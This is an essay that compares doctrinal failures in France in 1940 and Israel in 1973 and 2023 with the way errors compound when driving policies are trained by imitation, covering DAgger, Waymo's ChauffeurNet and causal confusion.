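| 13 May, 7 a.m. | The corps commander learns of the crossing; the army commander grasps its importance that evening | Rommel prepares his main crossing for later that morning |
| 13 May, afternoon | Troops at Sedan shelter from hours of bombing | Guderian's infantry cross in boats |
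| 13 May, 7 p.m. | Lafontaine receives two infantry regiments and two tank battalions for a counterattack | Infantry hold the far bank and wait for tanks |
| 14 May, about 4 a.m. | Lafontaine issues his attack order | Tanks are crossing the river |
| 14 May, after dawn | The attack gains ground, then fails | Tanks of the 1st Panzer Division drive it back |
| 14 May, afternoon | Flavigny's larger attack has not begun | All three of Guderian's panzer divisions are across |
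| 14 May, nightfall | Flavigny has postponed the attack and spread out his tanks | The bridgehead is 10 miles deep, and two divisions are heading west |
| 15 May | The postponed attack breaks up into local actions | Fighting continues at Stonne, south of Sedan, while the tanks drive on |

Nine hours passed between Lafontaine receiving his reserves and ordering them to attack. Weapons and Warfare attributes the delay partly to his training, since he wanted infantry and artillery ready to act together before he moved. Telephone lines also failed, soldiers fleeing from Sedan blocked the roads, and panic had spread through his division that evening. Even a bolder general would have lost some of those hours to these problems.

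A counterattack was still the right decision. At 7 p.m. the German infantry were tired and had no tanks, and two tank battalions could have seriously harmed them. The French tanks made progress even the next morning, before German tanks arrived. According to the French government's history site, Chemins de mémoire, one battalion retreated after two hours with heavy losses, and others waited nearby but received no orders to join in. Lafontaine had used the night to prepare a better attack, but the Germans gained far more from the same hours.

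Flavigny had a tank division and a motorized infantry division, enough to threaten the whole bridgehead. Huntziger wanted them to attack immediately after Lafontaine's reserves, over the same ground, but the tanks needed hours to refuel and get into position. By then Lafontaine's attack had failed, and Flavigny spread his tanks out to block roads and tracks. Each small group could delay a German patrol, but together they no longer amounted to an armored division. By following the doctrine of plugging, Flavigny had used up his means of counterattack. Weapons and Warfare treats this operation as the best explanation of why France achieved so little with its good tanks.

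A similar delay occurred near Dinant, under different commanders. Weapons and Warfare recounts that on the evening of 14 May, another French armored division stopped to refuel a few kilometers from Rommel's leading troops. Neither side knew the other was there. They met the next morning and fought for several hours, until Rommel broke off the action. Porch attributes such halts partly to the design of the French heavy tank, which could run for five hours at most because its maker had given it a stronger engine without enlarging the fuel tank.

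French commanders expected the German advance to lose momentum, as the advances of 1918 had. According to War History Online's *The German Breakthrough at Sedan, May 1940*, Guderian was 55 miles past Sedan by the end of 16 May. The French responded to a gap in the line as they had in 1918, but reserves now had hours to act instead of days, so the change was close to a concept shift.

### The new defense of June

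Gamelin lost his command to Maxime Weygand on 19 May. The next day German tanks reached the Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. Weygand had to defend the rivers Somme and Aisne with the forces that remained, and he gave up the idea of an unbroken line. Troops turned villages and woods into strongpoints from which they could fire in every direction. Weygand ordered them to stay even if tanks drove past. Gunners put old field guns in the strongpoints to fire directly at the tanks, while the infantry tried to stop the German foot soldiers and fuel trucks that followed.

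This defense in depth was much like the German system of 1917, and the French set it up in about two weeks. It worked better than their defense at Sedan. When the Germans attacked on the Somme on 5 June, the strongpoints south of Amiens and Péronne destroyed many tanks and held up two panzer corps. Four days later, French infantry near Rethel on the Aisne threw back several attempts to cross.

Near the coast, however, Rommel's division crossed the Somme by railway bridges that the French had not destroyed. It drove across open country between the defended villages and reached the Seine within four days. Weygand had very few reserves to counterattack whatever got through. France had lost many of its best divisions in the north, along with much of its armor and transport. About 60 French divisions now faced more than 100 German ones, and German aircraft controlled the sky. The Germans entered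 Paris on 14 June. If the French had used the same tactics on the Meuse in May, with the Seventh Army in reserve, they might well have stopped Guderian.

### What historians blame

Doughty puts much of the blame on doctrine. History of War's review of his book, *The Seeds of Disaster*, summarizes his argument that the French had prepared for a war like the last part of the First World War. Some critics in the army complained that certain tanks were too fast, since they only had to keep up with men on foot. But the reviewer notes that the Allied armies that won in Normandy in 1944 also used carefully planned bombardments and kept tanks and infantry together, and considers the slow French command system the worse fault. Command and doctrine are hard to separate, because central control was part of the doctrine. Still, Normandy is good evidence that careful preparation could work, at least for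 armies with plenty of radios and command of the air.

Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, thinks the campaign was lost before doctrine mattered. Gamelin prepared for one German course of action and sent his best forces into Belgium to meet it. His first plan kept much of the Seventh Army near Reims, within reach of Sedan, but his last one sent it to the Netherlands. Ng writes that the troops who stayed behind included three of France's weakest divisions, which stood exactly where the main attack came, and that this probably lost France the war. Ernest May, in *Strange Victory* (2000), sees the central failure as one of intelligence, because French leaders did not use what they knew to test their assumptions about German plans.

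In The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?*, the French officer Louis-Guilhem Larchet defends the doctrine. He argues that a country with half Germany's population and no room to retreat had good reason to prefer firepower and prepared positions. French troops followed the doctrine at Gembloux, Belgium, in mid-May and stopped German armor. Larchet blames Gamelin for breaking the army's rules by committing all of his strategic reserves, so in his view the greatest mistake of 1940 was not an imitation of 1918.

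Politics also mattered. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed a force of six armored divisions manned by 100,000 professional soldiers. Many republicans feared that a professional army might turn against the government or start a war. According to Doughty, the argument over who should serve in the tanks drew attention away from what tanks could do.

Others give more weight to chance and surprise, an approach that Porch (2022), in *Case Yellow*, contrasts with accounts of a France already rotten from within. Richardson (1999), in *Fall Gelb and the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, found that German planners could not see past the first tactical success and hoped that events would guide them afterward. Their victory was less certain than it looks in hindsight.

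The deployment plan explains why weak divisions met the attack at Sedan with so few reserves behind them, but not why those reserves moved so slowly or why the same thing happened near Dinant. Doctrine and poor communications explain that much better. The French choices of the 1920s were reasonable for a country short of men and money. The army's use of the eight months after the war began is harder to excuse, because it had the Polish campaign to study and mobilized troops to train. Campbell and McIntyre quote the diary of Pierre Roussel, a reservist who spent those months as a laborer, hardly ever saw a rifle and had only the vaguest idea how his unit's main weapons worked.

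## Israel's assumptions and tank tactics in October 1973

The victory that misled Israel in 1973 was only six years old, much more recent than the 22-year-old victories that misled the French in 1940. In June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed Egypt's air force, mostly on the ground, and Israeli tanks drove the Egyptian army out of the Sinai Peninsula within days. Israel also took the Golan Heights from Syria. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked at the same time to win their land back.

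The Israeli army's intelligence officers wrongly forecast that Egypt would not attack. In a separate mistake, its tank commanders met the attack with a method from 1967 that no longer worked.

### The Concept

Israeli officers called their forecast "the Concept". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, set out its two premises. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze the main airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. If both held, Israel was safe on both fronts as long as Egypt lacked that air power.

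The Concept had good evidence behind it. According to the journalist Abraham Rabinovich, writing in the *Jerusalem Post* 40 years later, Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, obtained documents from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser. The documents showed that Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, would not go to war until Moscow supplied bombers that could reach Israel's air bases and Scud missiles that could threaten Tel Aviv. But about a year before the war, Sadat concluded that the Soviets were unlikely to deliver these weapons and decided to fight without them.

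Sadat now planned a smaller war. Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a narrow strip of Sinai, within range of the anti-aircraft missiles on their own bank, until other countries intervened. An army with this aim did not need to bomb airfields. In *The Yom Kippur War*, the retired Israeli general Hacohen argues that Sadat chose a limited war because he was keenly aware of the strength of Israel's aircraft and tanks. Hacohen thinks Israel's leaders relied too much on deterrence. Their forces did deter Egypt from trying to reconquer all of Sinai, but the Concept did not allow for a war with any other aim.

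The army also counted on having time to call up its reserves, which made up most of its strength and took 48 to 72 hours to mobilize. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, had promised enough warning to do this in an orderly way. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the army had based its defense plans on it. Until 1967, Egypt had to move large forces into Sinai before it could threaten Israel, and Israel's conquest of Sinai removed that warning sign. The CIA, in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), points out that once Israeli troops stood on the canal, Egypt could get ready on its own side of the water, and Israel had to guess what it intended.

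### The warnings of September and October

In the spring of 1973, intelligence reports and troop movements suggested that war was close. The chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, put the army on alert. Zeira said there would be no war, and none came. Some analysts later concluded that Sadat had meant to attack and had postponed only because Syria wasn't ready. If so, Zeira was right by luck. His reputation rose anyway, and Elazar became reluctant to contradict him. Checking forecasts against outcomes usually exposes a bad assumption, but here it increased officers' trust in one.

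Israel received 11 warnings of an attack in September. King Hussein of Jordan flew in to deliver one of them to Prime Minister Golda Meir. On the Golan Heights, Major Shmuel Askarov, a tank officer, told Defense Minister Moshe Dayan that war was certain. Askarov remembered Zeira answering that there would not be another war for ten years.

Two days before Yom Kippur, analysts counted 1,350 Egyptian tanks and 2,000 guns in new aerial photographs of the canal, and estimated that there were 100,000 soldiers. About 450 Israelis held the forts across the canal. Zeira's staff explained the Egyptian forces as an exercise and the Syrian ones as a precaution against an Israeli attack. Egypt had held similar exercises before, and since 1971 its troops had rehearsed the crossing in full view of the Israelis. But the CIA notes that the Egyptians had never before brought their heavy ferries and bridges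 up to the canal. Their presence probably convinced General Ariel Sharon, who had commanded in Sinai until July, that war would start within 48 hours.

Lloyd (2018), in *The Yom Kippur War*, describes Military Intelligence's 5 October estimate. Thirty-nine paragraphs listed Arab preparations for war, and the last one rated the probability of an Egyptian attack as low.

Zeira also had listening devices on important Arab communication lines. According to the former intelligence analyst Uri Bar-Yosef, whose account Rabinovich follows, Zeira kept the devices off because using them risked discovery, but told Elazar they were on. Elazar and Dayan therefore took the lack of news from them as a sign that war was not coming. Zeira also worried about false alarms, with some reason, since a full call-up brought the Israeli economy to a standstill.

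That night Marwan met the head of Mossad in London and told him the attack would come the next day. At 4:30 a.m. the news reached Elazar. Military Intelligence expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it began at 2 p.m., only four hours after mobilization started.

The government set up the commission in November under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice, and it published its first report on 1 April 1974. The commission blamed "obdurate adherence" to the Concept, the promise of warning, and the failure to read the warnings correctly. It called for the removal of Zeira, his head of research Arye Shalev, and Elazar. Shalev testified that he had been willing to reassess the Concept from time to time, but the commission found that his department's evaluations never departed from it. Only one body in Israel evaluated intelligence, so the cabinet had no second estimate to compare with the first. The commission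 did not hold Dayan directly responsible, and it praised Meir for ordering full mobilization. But according to the Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War*, its report led to her resignation and the fall of the government.

### The tank charge of 1967

Major General Israel Tal had commanded the Armored Corps for seven years and given it a doctrine called "the totality of the tank". Most armies trained tanks to move with infantry and artillery. Tal argued that in open desert, tanks could charge alone, because enemy infantry had few places to hide and the speed of the charge would panic them. Tanks would outrun their artillery, but they had their own guns, and the air force could bomb whatever was left. The army could then spend less on artillery and infantry carriers and more on tanks.

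In 1967 the method worked, and Lester (2019), in *1973 Arab–Israeli War*, writes that this success silenced officers who had opposed it. The CIA adds that Israelis remembered the Egyptian soldiers who had thrown away their shoes to run faster, but forgot those who had returned to the Garadi pass again and again to block the Israeli advance. The charge had depended on several conditions that no longer held in 1973:

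| 1967 | 1973 |
|---|---|
| Egyptian infantry had few weapons that could stop a tank at close range | Each division that crossed the canal had about 800 anti-tank weapons |
| Israeli aircraft bombed in support of the tanks | Missiles kept aircraft from circling over the battlefield |
| Tanks reached the flanks and rear of Egyptian positions | Within two days, a continuous Egyptian line ran along the canal |
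| Israel struck first | Egypt struck first and was waiting for a counterattack |

The most important new weapon was the Sagger, a Soviet missile guided through a wire that trailed behind it. A soldier lying in the sand steered it with a joystick while watching the target through binoculars. It could destroy a tank 3,000 meters away, about as far as a tank gun could usefully fire, and took 20 to 30 seconds to travel that distance. Against tanks too close for the Sagger, soldiers used the RPG-7, a shoulder-fired rocket with a range of a few hundred meters.

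In 1967, it made sense for Israeli tanks to charge infantry. A tank was in danger only when it was very close, and the enemy usually ran before then. In 1973, a charging tank was in danger for the last three kilometers from soldiers who did not run and whom its crew could barely see. Tanks now needed to keep their distance and bring up infantry and artillery. This was a clear concept shift, because Egyptian infantry in the desert still looked much as they had in 1967 but the right response to them had changed.

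American troops encountered the missile in Vietnam in 1972, and Israel received details of it that year, according to Rabinovich. The Armored Corps appointed a team to develop tactics against it but did not tell the rest of the corps. When the war began, tank commanders saw nearby tanks explode and did not know why.

Egypt had designed its defense around the Israeli charge, just as the Germans had prepared for Nivelle's method in 1917. Egyptian planners expected Israeli tanks to attack between 30 minutes and two hours after the crossing, but their own tanks would not be ready to fight for 16 hours (Tovy, 2018, *Manifestations of the Egyptian Army's Actions in the US Army's 1976 Edition*). The infantry would have to hold out alone, so the planners gave them as many anti-tank weapons as they could carry and kept them close to the canal, where guns and anti-aircraft missiles on the other bank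 could protect them.

### The counterattacks of 6–8 October

Israel had about 250 tanks in its Sinai division. Major General Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the southern front, expected the Egyptian attack at 6 p.m. and kept most of the tanks back from the canal. Egyptian infantry crossed in rubber boats, cut off the forts and set up ambushes several kilometers inland. Israeli tanks then drove toward the forts in small groups, without infantry, to rescue the men inside. The Egyptians knew that Israeli doctrine forbade leaving dead or wounded soldiers behind, and they waited along the way.

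According to Lloyd, the division had lost two-thirds of its tanks by early the next morning. The CIA counts 150 to 160 tanks out of action within 24 hours, though crews later repaired many. One brigade started with 50 tanks and had 11 left.

Two reserve divisions arrived on 7 and 8 October without their own artillery, partly because the army lacked vehicles to move it. On the morning of 8 October, Major General Avraham Adan's division attacked toward the canal with two armored brigades. They advanced well at first, and some tanks may have reached the water. In the late afternoon the Egyptians drove them back with the heaviest missile fire of the war. One battalion charged into an ambush and lost almost all its tanks. The Egyptians captured its commander and showed him on television. By the next day, only 300 of the about 700 tanks Israel had sent into Sinai were in working order.

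Surprise helps explain why commanders repeated a method that was failing. A deputy division commander recalled that when surprised, "you react by executing the plans you've already prepared". Pausing would have been wiser, but the men in each fort were calling for help, and pausing meant leaving them behind.

On the Golan Heights, the Israeli army's training worked. Syrian tanks advanced in front of their infantry, and Israeli crews destroyed them with the accurate long-range gunnery that Tal had taught. By 11 October Syria may have lost 800 of its original 1,100 tanks. Missiles had a serious effect on this front only once, so the Israelis there could keep fighting much as they had trained.

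### The recovery

Tank crews in Sinai developed the first answer to the Sagger. They noticed that the missile flew slowly and had a red flare on its tail. Anyone who saw the flare shouted "missile" over the radio, and all the tanks in the unit began to move, which made them harder to hit and raised clouds of dust. They also fired toward the launch site. The operator had to steer the missile until it struck, so even fire that narrowly missed him could make him lose control of it. Several units worked out this drill independently.

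Senior commanders changed their tactics at about the same time. After 8 October they kept their tanks away from the Egyptian infantry, let Egyptian tanks advance, and fired on them from extreme range. Crews also tried firing at every place that might hide a missile team, but this wasted ammunition. An older method worked best, in which infantry protected the tanks from missile teams while the tanks protected the infantry from other tanks. The CIA judged that these methods had made the missiles manageable within four or five days of the first attack.

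Bringing back the infantry was difficult because the Armored Corps had trained its mechanized infantry for a war like that of 1967. When these troops had to fight on foot, they suffered more casualties than they might have. But infantry could do things that tanks could not. On 13 October, after a brigade failed to take a hill in Syria defended by missiles and a few tanks, two battalions of paratroopers captured it in a night attack.

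By 12 October the high command was considering whether to cross the canal. Matania and Seri-Levy reconstruct that day's meetings in INSS's *October 12, 1973*. The air force commander warned that he would soon have too few planes to support the army, and Elazar concluded that the war had to end by 14 October. The generals gave more thought to attacking across the canal at once than to waiting for the Egyptians to advance. The war cabinet's meeting then broke up when an intelligence report arrived.

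Two days later, the Egyptians advanced. One armored division sent just over 200 tanks forward and lost 118, almost all to Israeli tank fire. Egypt had spent years preparing to exploit the Israeli habit of charging, but its own armored attacks followed a fixed pattern that Israeli gunners quickly learned.

Israel began crossing the Suez Canal on the night of 15 October. Tanks cleared a corridor to the canal, and paratroopers crossed in rubber boats at about 1 a.m. The first tanks were operating on the far bank by 6 a.m. At an abandoned experimental farm beside the corridor, the Israelis lost 50 to 60 tanks in a close-range battle and claimed to have destroyed about 150 Egyptian ones. On the western bank, Israeli troops destroyed anti-aircraft missile sites as they advanced, and by 24 October they had surrounded Egypt's Third Army. But they never dislodged Egypt's Second Army from the eastern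 bank.

### Why the army adapted so fast

In *On Flexibility* (2011), the Israeli colonel Meir Finkel uses the recovery from the Sagger as one of his main examples. He argues that armies depend too much on intelligence and on predicting the next battlefield, which generally does not work, and that they should instead prepare to recover from surprises. He looks for flexibility in an army's doctrine, its organization and equipment, how its commanders think and give orders, and its means of learning lessons and spreading them quickly.

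Israel was strong in only some of these. Its doctrine was rigid, and its army had too few guns and infantry carriers to fight easily in another way. But it had trained sergeants and young officers to improvise, and a crew could report a discovery to its whole unit by radio. Equipment was also standardized, so a soldier trained on one Centurion tank could join the crew of any other. This helped during the confused mobilization, when many crew members did not know each other or their tanks. The army changed its tactics in days, while the German army on the Somme had taken months.

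Feedback on the tank tactics was also unusually clear, because the people who could change them saw the tanks burning after a failed charge. By contrast, only a war could prove the Concept wrong.

The Sagger also shows a limit to Finkel's argument. Israel had received details of the missile a year earlier, so it did not need to predict it. If the Armored Corps had told its crews to look for a hidden operator and a slow missile, they could have started the war with something like the drill they invented under fire. This would have been far easier than building a more flexible army.

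### How much the missiles mattered

According to later CIA figures, enemy tanks hit at least 75% of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war. In a sample of 119 disabled Israeli tanks, Sagger missiles had definitely destroyed 8 and possibly another 29. These figures contradict early accounts of the war, which claimed that missiles had made the tank obsolete.

These figures cover the whole war, including the Syrian front, where there were fewer missiles. The sample also leaves out tanks that Israel repaired and tanks left in Egyptian hands, many of which Saggers had probably hit. The CIA considers missiles the main cause of Israeli losses during the first two or three days in Sinai. The army charged without support in those days, so the low total for the war partly reflects how quickly crews adapted. But the missile was only part of the change. Determined infantry with rockets, covered by tanks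 and artillery on the far bank, would also have inflicted heavy losses on a charge.

Historians also disagree about which of the two mistakes did more harm. *Strategic surprise or fundamental flaws?* recounts that for about ten years most people blamed the lack of warning, and that many experts later blamed poor preparation for war. Murray (2014), in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, thinks the way the Arab armies fought surprised Israel more than the timing of the attack. Hacohen argues that with two or three more days' notice, the first battles in Sinai might have gone no better, or even worse.

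The events of 8 October support Hacohen, because the reserves had arrived by then and their attack still failed. But they had arrived in a hurry and without their artillery. With an earlier warning they would have had artillery, though they would probably have used their tanks the same way. On the Golan, where the existing tactics suited the battle, more tanks in place on the first day would almost certainly have saved lives.

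### The inquiries into 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas broke out of Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. In February 2025 the Israeli military released a summary of its investigation. According to Dawn's *Israeli military admits 'total failure' on Oct 7*, officers had believed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and that they would have ample warning if this changed. Nobody had challenged either belief for years. The two beliefs closely resemble the Concept and Zeira's promise.

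Israel again had evidence against its assumption. After fighting Hamas for 11 days in 2021, it concluded that the group was deterred. JNS, a news agency, reports that Military Intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan, known as "Jericho Wall", in 2022 and dismissed it as unrealistic. A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman later reviewed 25 of the military's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. Israel National News lists the six causes the panel found. The first is a "conceptual failure", a gap between how the military saw the threat from Gaza and what the threat was. The panel also found that the intelligence already collected could have prompted an alert if analysts had handled it professionally.

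The captured plan is strong evidence that the parallel is real, although the military was investigating itself, and officers who have all studied 1973 may be quick to see the same pattern again. The later mistake was worse in one way, because analysts in 2022 had the enemy's current plan and did not believe it, whereas the Egyptian documents Zeira trusted in 1973 had been accurate until about a year before the war. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the February findings also included a lack of internal review of intelligence estimates, half a century after the Agranat Commission had warned about relying on a single estimate.

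## Driving and flying programs trained to copy people

A cloned driving policy can fail on the same road where engineers recorded the demonstrations, as it did on the commuter's bend. This can happen without an opponent like Egypt, which in 1973 studied the Israeli tank charge and changed the conditions the charge depended on. The policy's own actions can change the situations it faces, and researchers have worked out how much damage this shift can do.

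### How small errors add up

Suppose a cloned policy drives for $T$ steps and picks the wrong action a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time in situations that the human met. If errors did not affect later steps, a policy with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would make an average of $T\varepsilon = 1$ mistake per drive of $T = 100$ steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions per second.

The worst case is very different:

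1. As long as the car stays where the human drove, the policy has a 1% chance of error at each step.
2. One error takes the car off the demonstrated path. The policy has no training data there, so every later action may be wrong too.
3. An error at step $t$ therefore spoils $T - t + 1$ steps, counting its own.
4. Adding this up over every step at which the error could happen gives

$$\varepsilon\,\big[T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big] = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \approx \frac{T^2\varepsilon}{2}$$

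With these numbers the sum is 50.5 wrong steps. This is an overcount, because a drive can have only one first mistake, and the exact figure is about 37. When $T\varepsilon$ is small, doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the general bound as $T^2\varepsilon$, twice the sum above. The bound is larger because $\varepsilon$ is only an average, so all the errors could fall on the first step. A policy with 1% error over 100 steps would then go wrong at the start of every drive and never recover. They also cite a milder example, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The formula for that example fits a mistake that carries forward until a second mistake happens to cancel it.

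| What a mistake does | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Costs one step | 1 |
| Persists until another mistake cancels it | 29 |
| Ruins the rest of the drive | 37 |
| Ruins the rest of the drive and always comes at the first step | 100 |

The row that best matches real driving depends on the road. A few centimeters of drift hardly matter in a wide lane but could be serious on a narrow bridge.

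### DAgger

An obvious remedy is to have the human show what to do in the situations that the policy gets itself into. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The human drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the engineers record the situations it reaches. The human may make some of the decisions in early rounds, so that a bad policy does not spend the whole round in a ditch.
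3. The human labels each recorded situation with the action they would have taken.
4. The engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The driver in round $i$ is the mixture

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

where $\pi^*$ is the human, $\hat\pi_i$ is the latest policy and $\beta_i$ is the human's share of the decisions. Often the simplest choice works best, with the human making every decision in the first round and none after that.

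If the final policy errs at rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the human takes over right afterward. On an open road $u$ is about 1, so the bound for the ten-second drive is about one mistake. Beside a cliff $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. Also, $\varepsilon$ now measures error in the policy's own situations rather than the human's. These are messier, and training is not guaranteed to reduce the error to 1%.

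Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A policy trained only on human laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so it had never demonstrated how to get unstuck. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert labeled those positions with the actions it would take, and the policies learned to jump free.

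Rounds of DAgger are easy to run in a game, but on a public road a half-trained policy would have to make its mistakes among other drivers, and someone would have to label the results. Much of the later work on cloning has therefore looked for ways to do without DAgger.

### When the penalty disappears, and when it gets worse

The squared penalty turns out to be avoidable in some cases. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, considered clones trained with the logarithmic loss, the one that penalizes a policy for giving a low probability to the human's choice. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone falls short of the expert by at most

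$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrated drives, $R$ is the largest total reward a drive can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The formula does not directly include $T$, the number of steps in a drive. If every step can earn up to one point, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$.

The proof bounds the chance that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in a whole drive, rather than at a single step. Until they disagree, they pass through the same situations, so this chance is the same whether the expert drives while the clone predicts or the other way round. It falls in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, and a clone that stays on the expert's path avoids the unfamiliar situations in which errors multiply.

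The result also requires that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do, and that some setting of those parameters reproduce the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues met the second condition in their experiments by giving the clone the same neural network design as its expert. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks then did not make the clone noticeably worse. A car company cannot give its policy the same design as a human driver. If no setting reproduces the expert exactly, longer tasks can again make the clone worse. This can also happen if the expert's choices vary at random, since the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with the square of the task's length.

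Under the favorable conditions, no online method, including DAgger, can beat plain cloning on every problem. Foster and colleagues still expect DAgger to help on particular problems, and they construct one in which the expert's first move is very complicated but any mistake in it is easy to correct. A clone has to learn the complicated move, while a DAgger policy can get it wrong and learn the correction.

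Imitation works best for choices from a list, such as the next word in a sentence. A program trained to copy a driver can match the choice "brake" exactly, but it can't match a steering angle to the last decimal, so it is slightly wrong at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own. The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings of the expert and produces a smooth policy without random choices.

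The argument uses two hypothetical systems that a learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections keep that system steady but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well must therefore destabilize one of the systems. In a simulation based on this idea, random commands or no commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

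Several changes reduce the damage. A policy can choose and carry out a short sequence of actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking. It can also sample its actions from a flexible distribution, as diffusion policies do by refining random noise into an action. Plain cloning is enough if the demonstrations are spread widely around the expert's usual path. If the system is unstable by itself, no change to the policy is enough, but widely spread demonstrations still help.

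The exponential result describes a worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and its performance held up. But chunking makes a large difference in practice. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) tested it on simulated robot arms, using scripted demonstrators that mimic human movement. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better. A shortage of data can't explain this, because the demonstrators supplied unlimited fresh examples. Compounding error may not fully explain it either, since Park and Levine cite work in which a policy that chose a new action at every step, but acted on outdated observations, did as well as chunking.

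Chunking has a drawback for vehicles. A car moving at 50 kilometers per hour travels about seven meters if it goes half a second without using new images.

### Waymo's synthetic mistakes

Waymo ran into the limits of cloning well before its robotaxis had trouble in a blackout, with school buses and in floods. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy on 30 million examples of human driving, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. They made its job easier by replacing camera images with a top-down map that showed lanes, traffic lights, the planned route, and other road users as boxes. The policy also only had to output a path, which a separate controller turned into steering and braking.

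Even after training on thirty million examples, the policy would get stuck behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street or hit it, where it could have edged past. DAgger addresses such failures by having people demonstrate what to do after the policy's own mistakes. Bansal and colleagues wanted to avoid this, so they created mistakes artificially. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a meter in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original end point. This gave them examples of recovery that no driver had to perform. In training, they gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the policy would not develop a habit of swerving.

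Some altered paths ran into other cars or off the road. The team kept these on purpose because the human drivers had not crashed, so the recordings contained no examples of crashes. Extra terms in the loss penalized any overlap with another object and any departure from the road. The training was no longer pure imitation, since the engineers were directly specifying what counted as bad. The finished policy drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. Bansal and colleagues thought that merging and other highly interactive maneuvers might still need reinforcement learning.

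Four years later, Waymo researchers and colleagues at Google and Berkeley tried that. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and maximized a weighted sum of two goals:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the reward $R$ that the policy collects by driving in simulation, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The second is ordinary imitation of the recorded drivers, weighted by $\lambda$. The reward only penalized the policy for coming within a meter of another vehicle or of the road's edge. The policy learned everything else about normal driving by imitation.

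To find hard cases, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which ten-second scenes would lead an existing Waymo planner into a collision or near miss. On the hardest 1% of scenes, combining imitation with reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. The combination also beat reinforcement learning alone, which swerved more and accelerated abruptly. In easy scenes, which the recordings covered well, imitation alone performed well.

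Training on only the hardest 1% of the data made the pure clone much worse, but not the combined policy. There are probably too few examples of rare scenes to copy but enough to practice on. An important limitation of the tests is that the other cars replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake or make room when the policy did something new.

### Causal confusion and the copycat shortcut

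ChauffeurNet had another problem, which recovery examples alone would not have solved. Its policy received the car's recent path as an input. In the recordings, a driver approaching a stop sign is already slowing down, so a policy can predict the next moment accurately by continuing the slowdown. When such a policy drives by itself, nothing starts the slowdown and the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues removed the past path from half of the training examples, so the policy had to use other cues, such as the sign.

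*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the general problem, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical symptom as low error on recordings but poor performance once the policy is in control. Giving a policy more information can therefore make it perform worse. If a driving policy receives the car's speed as an input, it may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, because a stopped car in the recordings is nearly always still stopped a moment later.

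In the copycat shortcut, the misleading cue is the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the shortcut as widespread among policies that see their own history. It arises because repeating the previous action usually matches what the driver did. At ten samples per second, a driver who brakes for three seconds produces 30 examples of braking, and in 29 of them the previous action was also braking. A policy that always repeats its last action gets those 29 right but misses the first, when the driver saw a reason to brake.

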